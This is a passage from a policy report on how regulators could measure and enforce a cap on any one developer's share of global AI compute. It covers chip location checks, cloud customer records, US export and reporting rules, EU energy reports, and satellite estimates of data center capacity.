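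Other evidence supports Foster. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100s. Transformer reports that, according to Nvidia, its GPUs can already gather the necessary data. Nvidia also has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, but it hasn't publicly confirmed that the technology to carry out the act exists. The demonstration doesn't establish whether the method would work reliably on millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

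Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, saying that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It adds that companies could choose on-site audits for data centers with no outside network connection, which couldn't answer a ping. The bill's text addresses the complaint about kill switches, but any system that sends signed replies to outside servers still has to be secure against misuse.

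The act would help a share cap less than its supporters' arguments might suggest, because it covers only exported chips. SpaceX could buy another million GPUs for its Memphis site without any duty to verify their location. The act also allows company attestations, which would be weak evidence about a company close to a cap. It would mainly help by making chip designers build and test location-verification technology, which a domestic registry could then use. CNAS's 2025 paper also proposed that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers, which would bring the US closer to a registry than location checks alone.

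### Location is not use

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that knowing a chip's location reveals little without context, since a chip in Singapore could serve very different users. The objection is even stronger for a share cap than for export controls, which depend partly on the country a chip is in. One company's chips may be spread over several continents, and rivals' chips may sit in the same building. A chip that replies to a signal within one millisecond must be within 150 km of the sender. In northern Virginia, an area that size includes data centers of several hyperscalers.

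Renting makes the problem worse, because customers can use chips from anywhere. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses remote cloud access as a weakness of controls that follow the hardware. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the use of about 276,000 H100e passed from one developer to another. A ping would have given the same result before and after the deal, as would a registry that recorded only owners and sites.

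## Using cloud customer records to see who rents compute

SpaceX's contract and billing records show that Anthropic is using Colossus 1. Cloud providers have similar records for nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, since the two developers own almost no chips. To enforce a cap on use, a regulator would have to collect these records from every large cloud provider and add up each customer's compute.

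### What a provider already knows

Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the hour, so they know how many chips of each model a customer had and for how long. A thousand chips rented for a day come to 24,000 chip-hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to find out what else cloud companies record. The table applies the findings to a share cap.

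| Record | Do providers have it? | Use for a share cap |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Shows who signed the contract |
| Chip model, number of chips and hours | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | Gives the customer's capacity |
| A cluster's power draw and network traffic | Yes | Provides a check on the bill |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Shows how much capacity is idle |
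| Customer's code and data | No | None |

A share cap requires less monitoring of cloud customers than most other AI rules would. Heim and colleagues also wanted providers to detect whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one. In one experiment they cite, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that real data centers are more varied than the test conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A cap on all the capacity available to a developer avoids this problem because idle chips, training and inference all count, but a cap on research compute alone would still require providers to tell workloads apart.

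Providers also know about large rentals in advance. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that customers usually negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team, and that a shortage of chips forces them to ask early. A regulator could therefore require notice when a customer reserves a large block of chips, and start counting them on the day they become available.

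Heim and colleagues would require companies that run their own chips to keep similar records. A technology company could not escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to list itself as a customer. Google would then have to record DeepMind's use as it records Anthropic's, and those records would replace the rough estimates of DeepMind's share of Google's chips.

### What one provider can't see

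A provider knows which company signed the contract but may not know which group it belongs to. Egan and Heim would adapt the checks that banks make, with providers collecting proof of incorporation, lists of directors and the names of "beneficial owners", the people who control a company or own at least 25% of it. Banks look for people because they want to catch criminals. Applying a share cap requires knowing the ultimate parent, which is a company, so providers should ask customers for the whole chain of ownership. Otherwise two subsidiaries of one developer could appear as unrelated customers.

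The customer may also be another cloud company that rents the chips out again. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate such resale where relevant, but a provider can't easily force a reseller to name its customers.

The third gap is compute that the customer rents from other clouds. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their money across banks and days, which is called structuring. A developer could similarly split its rentals across clouds. If each cloud reported only customers with more than 16,000 H100e, or 0.1% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, a developer could hide 800,000 H100e, or 5% of the world total, by renting 16,000 from each of 50 clouds. With a threshold of 1,000 H100e, it could hide only 0.3% across the same number of clouds.

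Splitting compute into small clusters makes large training runs harder, because they need closely connected chips. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far above or far below a high threshold. But a developer could serve its customers from many small clusters and keep its large ones for training, so the reporting threshold should still be low.

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 draft rule

Egan and Heim made their proposal in October 2023, mainly to give the US government warning of dangerous AI development and to close a gap in export controls. Chinese companies weren't allowed to buy certain chips but could rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed banning these rentals completely because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

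Their checks would start when a customer's total operations passed a threshold, initially about the amount used to train a model such as GPT-4. That total never falls, so a small customer that kept renting would eventually reach the threshold. To apply a share cap, the regulator instead needs the customer's capacity over a fixed period, but it can calculate both figures from the same chip-hours.

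Banking history suggests that a reporting duty achieves little without penalties. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the US bank reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Besides keeping records, providers would check customers' claims and could refuse compute to customers who broke the rules. Under a share cap, a provider could refuse to rent more chips to a developer at its limit. The regulator would have to tell the provider when to refuse, since no provider knows the developer's total compute.

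By then the US government had drafted a rule. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. The main duties were:

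- Providers and their foreign resellers would run a "Customer Identification Program" to verify and document who their customers were, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains.
- Providers would report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider that deliberately ignored the signs would count as knowing about it.
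- BIS could ban or restrict cloud sales to particular foreign persons or places linked to cyberattacks, a power described by Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Cloud Customer*.

The proposal covered far more than AI chips. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that it applied to services such as domain name resolution, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and required audits and government approval of each provider's program.

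The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and the government does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. He issued the 2021 order himself in the last days of his first term, so the government may still have a basis for a narrower rule.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have been of little use for a share cap, because it covered only foreign customers and the five developers with the most measured compute are American. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers that use compute on a frontier scale, which a share cap would certainly require.

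### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US government eventually used export controls to regulate cloud access. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a US license to receive advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026). But until this November, the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a data center in a third country.

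BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the sender knows that the center will give certain companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of compute. The requirement covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments.

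Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

The same threshold allows 300 GB200s or 200 GB300s, but about 5,070 H20s. This limit is tiny compared with a share cap, since 758 H100s are less than 0.005% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If 50 clouds each reported every customer above it, a developer could rent at most about 38,000 H100e across them without being reported, or 0.24% of the total.

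Several parts of the counting method would suit a share cap:

- **Ultimate parent.** A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.
- **Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to a single site or to several that share resources and balance work between them as one system.
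- **Indirect access.** A data center can't ignore a customer that reaches its chips through a reseller.
- **Changes of use.** If a data center later starts serving a covered company above the threshold, it needs a license then, even if it bought the chips for someone else.

The method still doesn't produce a company's total. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected clouds. Each cloud supplies 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, but the developer has 33.2 million in total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether to separate the chips that serve covered customers from the rest. A share cap should not give operators these choices, because all of a developer's chips add to its share, whether or not anyone has linked them.

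BIS also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. It refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If a data center gives 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million. An export control could use either reading, but a share cap requires a separate total for each group.

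The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. BIS considers them less of a threat, but the exemption would leave a gap in any total of compute. The rule also doesn't cover American developers. However, US companies that want to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without the license that others need must meet reporting requirements, so BIS will learn something about the chips they hold overseas.

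Data centers that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Their applications could give BIS its first systematic evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The evidence would be incomplete, because some centers might stop serving those customers instead of applying.

### Adding up one developer's compute across three clouds

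Suppose a developer that owns no chips rents from three clouds during a 30-day month. Cloud C owns half of the GB200s it supplies to the developer and rents the other half from Cloud A. Both clouds must report indirect customers, so both report that half.

| Report | Chips | Days | Million chip-hours | Million H100e-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A, direct rental | 1,000,000 H100s | 1–30 | 720 | 720 |
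| Cloud A, through Cloud C | 250,000 GB200s | 1–20 | 120 | 304 |
| Cloud B | 1,500,000 Trainium2s | 16–30 | 540 | 356 |
| Cloud C | 500,000 GB200s | 1–20 | 240 | 607 |

The last column counts each Trainium2 as 0.66 H100e and each GB200 as 2.53, and its four rows add up to 1,987 million H100e-hours. Dividing by the 720 hours in the month gives an average capacity of 2.76 million H100e. If the world's operating total is 16 million H100e, the developer's share is 17.3%, which is above a 16% cap.

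But the second row is part of the fourth. Without it, the total is 1,684 million H100e-hours:

$$\frac{1{,}684 \text{ million}}{720} \approx 2.34 \text{ million H100e}$$

The share falls to 14.6%, within the cap. The regulator can find the overlap if both clouds report the same contract number or, if there is a chip registry, the same serial numbers.

Asking both clouds to report the resold chips is still worthwhile. If Cloud C were abroad and reported nothing, Cloud A's second row would still show half of what the developer had through Cloud C. The regulator would calculate a share of 12.0%, compared with 9.3% if Cloud A had reported only its direct customers.

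The average also hides large changes during the month:

| Days | Chips available | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | H100s and GB200s | 2.27 million H100e | 14.2% |
| 16–20 | All three kinds | 3.26 million H100e | 20.3% |
| 21–30 | H100s and Trainium2s | 1.99 million H100e | 12.4% |

The developer's share peaks at 20.3%, well over the cap, but only for five days. The regulator can't calculate this peak from monthly chip-hours alone and needs the start and end dates of each rental. If the Trainium2s had arrived on day 21, just after the GB200s left, the peak would have been 14.2%.

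The rule would have to specify whether the limit applies to a developer's peak share or its average. A limit on the peak is stricter, but it could penalize a developer for briefly keeping its old chips while it moved to new ones. A limit on the average is looser, especially over a long period. If the developer had only the million H100s in the other two months of the quarter, its quarterly average would be 9.0%. A monthly average is probably the better main test, because a few days of extra compute add little to a training run that lasts months. A higher limit on the peak, such as 25%, would also stop a developer from renting an enormous fleet for one week.

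Resellers need a total of their own too. For any company:

$$\text{used} = \text{owned} + \text{rented from others} - \text{rented to others}$$

Cloud C owns 250,000 of the GB200s, rents another 250,000 from other companies and rents out all 500,000, so it uses none of them itself. Across all companies the rentals cancel, because every chip one company rents out is rented by another. So if unrented chips are counted as used by their owner, total use must equal total ownership. If the reports show 17 million H100e in use but only 16 million owned, someone has either counted a million twice or failed to report owning them.

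### Keeping customers' information confidential

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed so that even the provider can't see the data. Calculating an actor's share of compute doesn't conflict with this, because it uses billing records, not what customers run. It also needs less personal information than bank-style checks. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of key staff and owners, which a regulator could leave out if it only wanted to identify the parent company.

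The amount of compute a developer rents can be a trade secret. Rivals who saw a sudden increase might infer that the developer was about to train a much larger model. Some of those rivals are cloud companies. Google knows how many chips Anthropic rents from Google, but if cloud companies pooled their records to catch structuring, Google would also learn how many Anthropic rents from Amazon and Microsoft. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim therefore ask the government to publish guidance, and note that US authorities have already accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks.

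They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Two cloud providers could use it to identify shared customers. It wouldn't by itself add up those customers' chips, and it would miss a developer that used a different subsidiary at each provider unless both lists identified the ultimate parent in the same way.

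It would be simpler for each cloud to report its own figures to a single agency, and no cloud would see another's. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to run their scheme, and Heim and colleagues say that providers must report in a standard form so that developers can't evade the rules by splitting their work. For a share cap, a monthly report could contain just the customer's ultimate parent, the chip models and numbers, the dates and any cloud from which the provider rents the chips. Providers would keep the detailed logs and hand them over only if something looked wrong.

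The agency would still have to be careful about what it published. If it announced that a developer had 11% of a 16-million total, anyone could calculate that the developer had 1.76 million H100e. If it said only that the developer was below the cap, it would reveal much less. A cloud ordered to stop renting to a customer would also learn that the customer had reached the limit, which is hard to avoid if clouds are to enforce the cap.

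A central record of every developer's compute would be a target for spies, and a government could misuse it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of government overreach, but argue that the privacy problem is smaller for a few large corporations than for individuals, whom data protection law covers more strictly. The small number of customers should also limit the cost. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but they had to check millions of customers, while a share cap concerns only customers that rent chips on a large scale.

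Some customers might move to clouds in countries without such rules. Egan and Heim would try diplomacy first, backed by the threat of withholding American chips. That threat would put far more pressure on a cloud that depends on Nvidia's chips than on one that runs on Huawei's.

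## Reporting and observing data centers

Cloud records show compute use by customer, but a regulator could also measure compute by data center. Nearly every AI chip in use is in a data center, and a large data center is hard to hide. Governments can require operators to report what is inside, and outsiders can estimate some of it from satellite images and public documents.

### What a facility report needs

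To support a share calculation, a report on one data center would have to state:

- who operates the building, who owns the chips, and the ultimate parent of each
- which tenants can use the chips, how many each has and for how long
- the models and numbers of AI chips
- the IT power
- the date on which each group of chips started running

The operator and the chip owner are often different companies. In a colocation data center, the operator provides space, power and cooling, and its customers install their own servers. Large sites open in stages, so each group of chips needs its own date.

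The power figure is useful mainly as a check on the others. Suppose an operator reports 30,000 GB200s and 25,000 H100s, which together count as 100,900 H100e. At 2,090 watts per GB200 and 1,453 watts per H100, they need about 99 MW of IT power. If the site has 130 MW, the other 31 MW might run ordinary servers or up to 37,500 H100e of unreported GB200s, so an inspector would have a reason to visit.

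Power alone is a poor guide to compute, as Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest sites show.

| Site (owner) | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has 63% more power than Fairwater Atlanta but only 6% more compute. A regulator that recorded only electricity would rank New Carlisle first, although it is third in compute. A site's figures can also vary with their date. Epoch AI has also put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, a third more than in the table, perhaps because the two figures describe different stages of construction.

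Annual energy use is an even worse guide, because data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity. A site with 100 MW of IT power that averages 70% uses 613 gigawatt-hours a year, the same as a 70 MW site running at full power all year.

### The US plan to register computing clusters

The 2023 executive order on AI told the US Commerce Department to make companies report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. It would have covered any cluster with a peak speed above $10^{20}$ operations per second, without sparsity, if network links faster than 300 gigabits per second connected its machines. At the H100's 8-bit rating, the threshold is:

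$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \text{ H100e}$$

The definition doesn't specify a number format. At 16 bits, where an H100 runs half as fast, the same threshold would be about 101,000 H100s, so a company with 70,000 could argue that it had nothing to report.

BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies. Each quarter, these companies would have had to notify BIS of any cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The advance notice would suit a share cap well, since a regulator could warn a company before it received the chips.

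The high threshold is a bigger problem. A company with 20 unconnected sites of 50,000 H100e each would have a million H100e, or 6% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and would report none of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggested that a threshold of $10^{19}$ operations per second, about 5,000 H100e, might be better. It argued that a cluster at BIS's threshold could take just 11 days to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, the size at which the run itself became reportable. The lower threshold would also suit a share cap, because 20 sites just below it would hold only 0.6% of the world's compute.

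The institute also asked BIS to collect the model and number of chips in every US data center. BIS's text required only notice of a cluster and left other details to follow-up questions. Even so, BIS's was the only reporting plan discussed here that would have measured AI computing power directly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never took effect. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it three months later. A website that tracks federal rules still lists it as a proposal. BIS had already collected some of the same information once, through a compulsory and confidential survey in January 2024. The survey relied on the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the president to demand reports and inspect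 records and premises. That power didn't come from the revoked order, so a later administration could try to use it again while the act remained in force.

### Europe's energy reports

The EU requires data centers to report, but the requirement is about energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 345 H100s or 240 GB200s. By May 15 each year, operators report on the previous calendar year, including the names of the owner and operator, the location, the month the site opened, its IT power and its energy use.

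Those fields include much of the data needed to calculate a share, but not the chips. A summary by EUDCA, the European data center association, lists 31 items. None is specifically about AI chips, and the two closest items cover the capacity of servers and storage equipment.

The reports also don't identify tenants. A colocation operator may collect figures from its customers through an anonymous system, so the database might never show whose servers the figures cover.

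IT power is a yearly average, so it understates the year-end capacity of a fast-growing site. If a site's capacity grew steadily by a factor of 2.6 during the year, the average would be 36% below its December capacity. A regulator that divided this average by a December world total would understate the owner's share by 36%.

Many operators don't comply. About 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Confidentiality concerns compromised the second round, and unusually open data from the Netherlands exposed persistent errors, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). National governments have struggled too, as the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to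 implement necessary systems'* describes.

The European Commission and national governments can see the individual reports but must keep them confidential, so outsiders get only national and EU totals. Even a regulator with full access couldn't calculate shares from a database that lacks most sites, especially if companies near a cap didn't report.

Changes now under discussion wouldn't add the missing chip data. The Commission's 2026 draft rating scheme for data centers doesn't address the efficiency of IT equipment, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee notes that a review due by March 2029 might consider performance indicators for that equipment.

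### The new US energy survey

The US government doesn't yet have a comprehensive record of how much electricity data centers use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates the national total by combining data on equipment shipments with models of how much power each device and cooling system uses.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is trying to collect the data directly. In March 2026 it started voluntary pilot studies in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity, cooling and some details of the servers. The following month, after two senators asked for a compulsory survey, the agency's head wrote that it planned to develop one, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

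On November 27, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the form would go to about 1,400 data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. EIA plans to start in 2027 and is taking comments until January 26. Its notice doesn't list the questions or state whether data centers would have to answer. It describes the subject as energy use and related physical and operational characteristics, so the survey seems unlikely to count AI chips.

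EIA would collect the answers under a confidentiality law that allows their use only for statistical purposes. The agency could publish national totals but couldn't give one company's answers to a regulator enforcing a cap.

Other US measures also record electricity. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, federal energy regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that use at least 50 MW. The outlet also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would require the EIA to add computing sites to an existing electricity form. A list from utilities would be a useful check because it doesn't depend on the data center's owner, though it could miss a site that generates its own power.

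The table compares the four main measures. It converts power into H100e, with the lower figure for a site that has only H100s and the higher figure for one that has only GB200s. For the 50 MW threshold, it also subtracts power for cooling and other building loads.

| Measure | Status | Smallest site covered | In H100e | Records AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster rule | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | $10^{20}$ operations per second | 50,500 | Total computing power only |
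| EU energy reports | In force | 500 kW of IT power | 345–605 | No |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed in 2026 | 1 MW of IT capacity | 690–1,210 | Probably not |
| US large-customer list | Approved | 50 MW of electricity use | 25,000–50,000 | No |

The energy measures with low thresholds would cover almost every site relevant to a share cap, while the cluster rule would have collected more useful information from far fewer sites. The simplest improvement would be to add chip models, chip counts and tenants to an energy form. Voltgrid News calculates that the EIA form would take about 8.7 hours per response, and an operator that already knows which chips it has shouldn't need much longer to list them.

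### Finding a site and measuring it from outside

Outside researchers can find data centers without new laws. Epoch AI uses company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county. They found a large area of newly cleared land and then buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

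AI data centers usually have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories can look similar, so the researchers look for all three features together. Free, low-resolution images taken every few days show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less let the researchers count the fans on each cooling unit. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a data center is running yet.

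Permits provide some details that the images can't show. Backup generators burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But plans change, and the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load. Some local governments don't put permits online.

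The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling system has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI studied hundreds of cooling products to learn how capacity depends on the type of unit, its size and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity of one cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

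The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling.

Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another estimate for comparison, its model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model to those cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes especially large errors. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much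 for a building of that size.

The last step is to convert power into chips. If the number of chips is public, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it assumes that the site contains the chips the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, that means a mix of two generations of TPUs. If this assumption is wrong, the compute estimate will be wrong even if the power estimate is right.

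### Abilene from six sources

Epoch AI had six sources for the power of Oracle's Abilene data center, such as reported power figures and estimates based on the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The results ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which need more electricity than evaporative cooling. If total power is 1.4 times IT power, as Epoch AI usually assumes for all but the most efficient companies, 147 MW leaves 105 MW for IT equipment. That is enough for about 50,000 GB200s, or 127,000 H100e. The lowest of the six sources would give 120,000 H100e and the highest 164,000. If the ratio were 1.2 instead of 1.4, the central estimate would rise to 148,000, an increase about half as large as the gap between the lowest and highest sources.

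Epoch AI estimates the whole site at 1.019 million H100e. The spread of the six sources would put it between about 960,000 and 1.32 million. The more cautious factor of 1.4, which describes Epoch AI's estimates in general, would give a range of 730,000 to 1.43 million. If 39 million H100e are now in operation worldwide, as the earlier projection implies with a one-quarter lag, Abilene has 2.6% of the total, or 1.9% to 3.7% using the wider range.

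An error of about one percentage point could decide a close case, but errors at different sites partly cancel. If a company had ten sites of equal size, each with an unrelated error of this kind, the 80% range for its total would be only about 11% either way. A mistake common to all ten sites, such as assuming the wrong chip model, would not cancel.

### How much of the world the datasets cover

In April 2025, public lists included only a small part of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered about 500 systems and estimated that these made up 10–20% of global capacity. Judging by estimates of chip production and sales, the systems accounted for about 10% of the performance of all AI chips ever made and about 15% of what the largest companies owned.

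The dataset's coverage was also uneven. It relied heavily on announcements and included about half the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. It included few TPUs, because Google rarely publicizes where it installs them. The researchers thought the overall distribution was still broadly representative, but the missing TPUs would have made Google's share of the dataset much lower than its share of the world's chips.

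Epoch AI's newer database covers far more compute with far fewer entries. Its 96 data centers have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and about 46% of the world's operating AI compute. Searching for buildings finds sites that no one has announced, and a few very large sites now contain much of the world's compute. The database is mostly American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance it.

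Coverage at this level can show that a company is over a cap but not that it is under one. A company whose known sites held 20% of the world total would exceed a 16% cap, but one whose known sites held 10% might have another 10% elsewhere. Even if the true coverage were 79%, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the missing 21% would be more than the cap. Sales estimates can narrow this gap by putting an upper bound on the total number of chips a company could have bought.

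### What goes unseen

Small sites probably account for much of the missing compute. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW may have gone unnoticed and could add up to a significant amount. A company with 50 sites of 50 MW each, filled with GB200s, would have about 3 million H100e, or 8% of the projected world total.

Some larger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

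An outsider may estimate a shared building's total compute correctly and still not know how much each customer uses. Cloud companies often keep secret which customers use a site and how much of it each one has. Counting fans doesn't show how a building is divided among its tenants, so those shares have to come from contracts or cloud records.

AI chips inside general-purpose data centers are even harder to count, because the same cooling and electricity also serve ordinary servers. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) lists 403 large US data centers with an average capacity of about 40 MW, or 16 GW altogether. A regulator who divided that total by 1.3 to allow for cooling, and assumed the rest of the power ran H100s, would get about 8.5 million H100e. That is well above the 6.7 million that Epoch AI's figures imply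 for all the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2024. Much of the power must have gone to other equipment, and only the operators or someone inspecting the racks could tell how much.

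## Deciding whether a cap has been broken

Chip registries, cloud records and data center reports are different ways of counting the same chips, so a regulator that has all three can check each against the others. The counts will rarely match exactly, and the regulator has to work out why they differ and how sure it must be before it acts against a company. The examples below use a cap of 25%.

### Accounting for every chip

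Every chip that leaves a packaging plant has to be somewhere:

$$\text{made} = \text{running} + \text{in transit} + \text{in stock} + \text{retired} + \text{missing}$$

The missing chips are whatever remains after the regulator has counted the rest. Suppose the plants have made 10 million chips, each worth one H100e, and the registry places them as follows:

| Status | Million chips |
|---|---|
| Running | 8.0 |
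| In transit | 0.6 |
| In stock | 0.9 |
| Retired, with proof | 0.3 |
| Missing | 0.2 |
| **Total made** | **10.0** |

The number of missing chips limits how far hidden chips could change a company's share. If the registry shows Company B running 1.9 million chips, its share of running chips is 23.8%. If B secretly ran all the missing chips too, it would have 2.1 million out of 8.2 million, or 25.6%. If someone else ran them, B would have 23.2%. A gap of only 2% in the records is therefore enough to leave it unclear whether B has broken the cap.

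The closest legal equivalent to such a balance sheet was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), which would have required trusted companies to account for their chips at each facility every February and August. The reports would have covered parent companies and subsidiaries, and included chips bought, moved, installed or not yet installed, as well as those lost through damage, failure or resale.

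The US government has since rescinded most of the rule but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept an exception for companies that make or store advanced chips before export. In the 2025 text, that exception requires a count of the chips entering and leaving each facility, updated at least every six months. Those records would help a regulator check the chips in transit and in stock.

### When the records disagree

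The next table breaks down the 8 million running chips by owner and compares three sources. The use records combine the chips each owner uses itself with the chips it rents out.

| Owner | Registry (millions) | Data center reports (millions) | Use records (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Company B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Company C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Everyone else | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
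| **Total** | **8.0** | **8.1** | **7.7** |

Company B has 300,000 more chips in data centers than the registry lists as running. It may have switched on chips that the registry still lists as in stock, or bought chips from smaller firms without reporting the transfer. Only the purchases would add to B's total under a cap on ownership, because the chips in its own warehouse were already counted. Inspectors could tell which happened by checking the serial numbers in the racks.

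Two of the three sources agree on 1.9 million for B, but their agreement is weak evidence if B supplied both figures. If the higher figure comes from an independent company that runs the buildings, it deserves more weight. That figure would put B over the cap, with 27.2% of the running chips.

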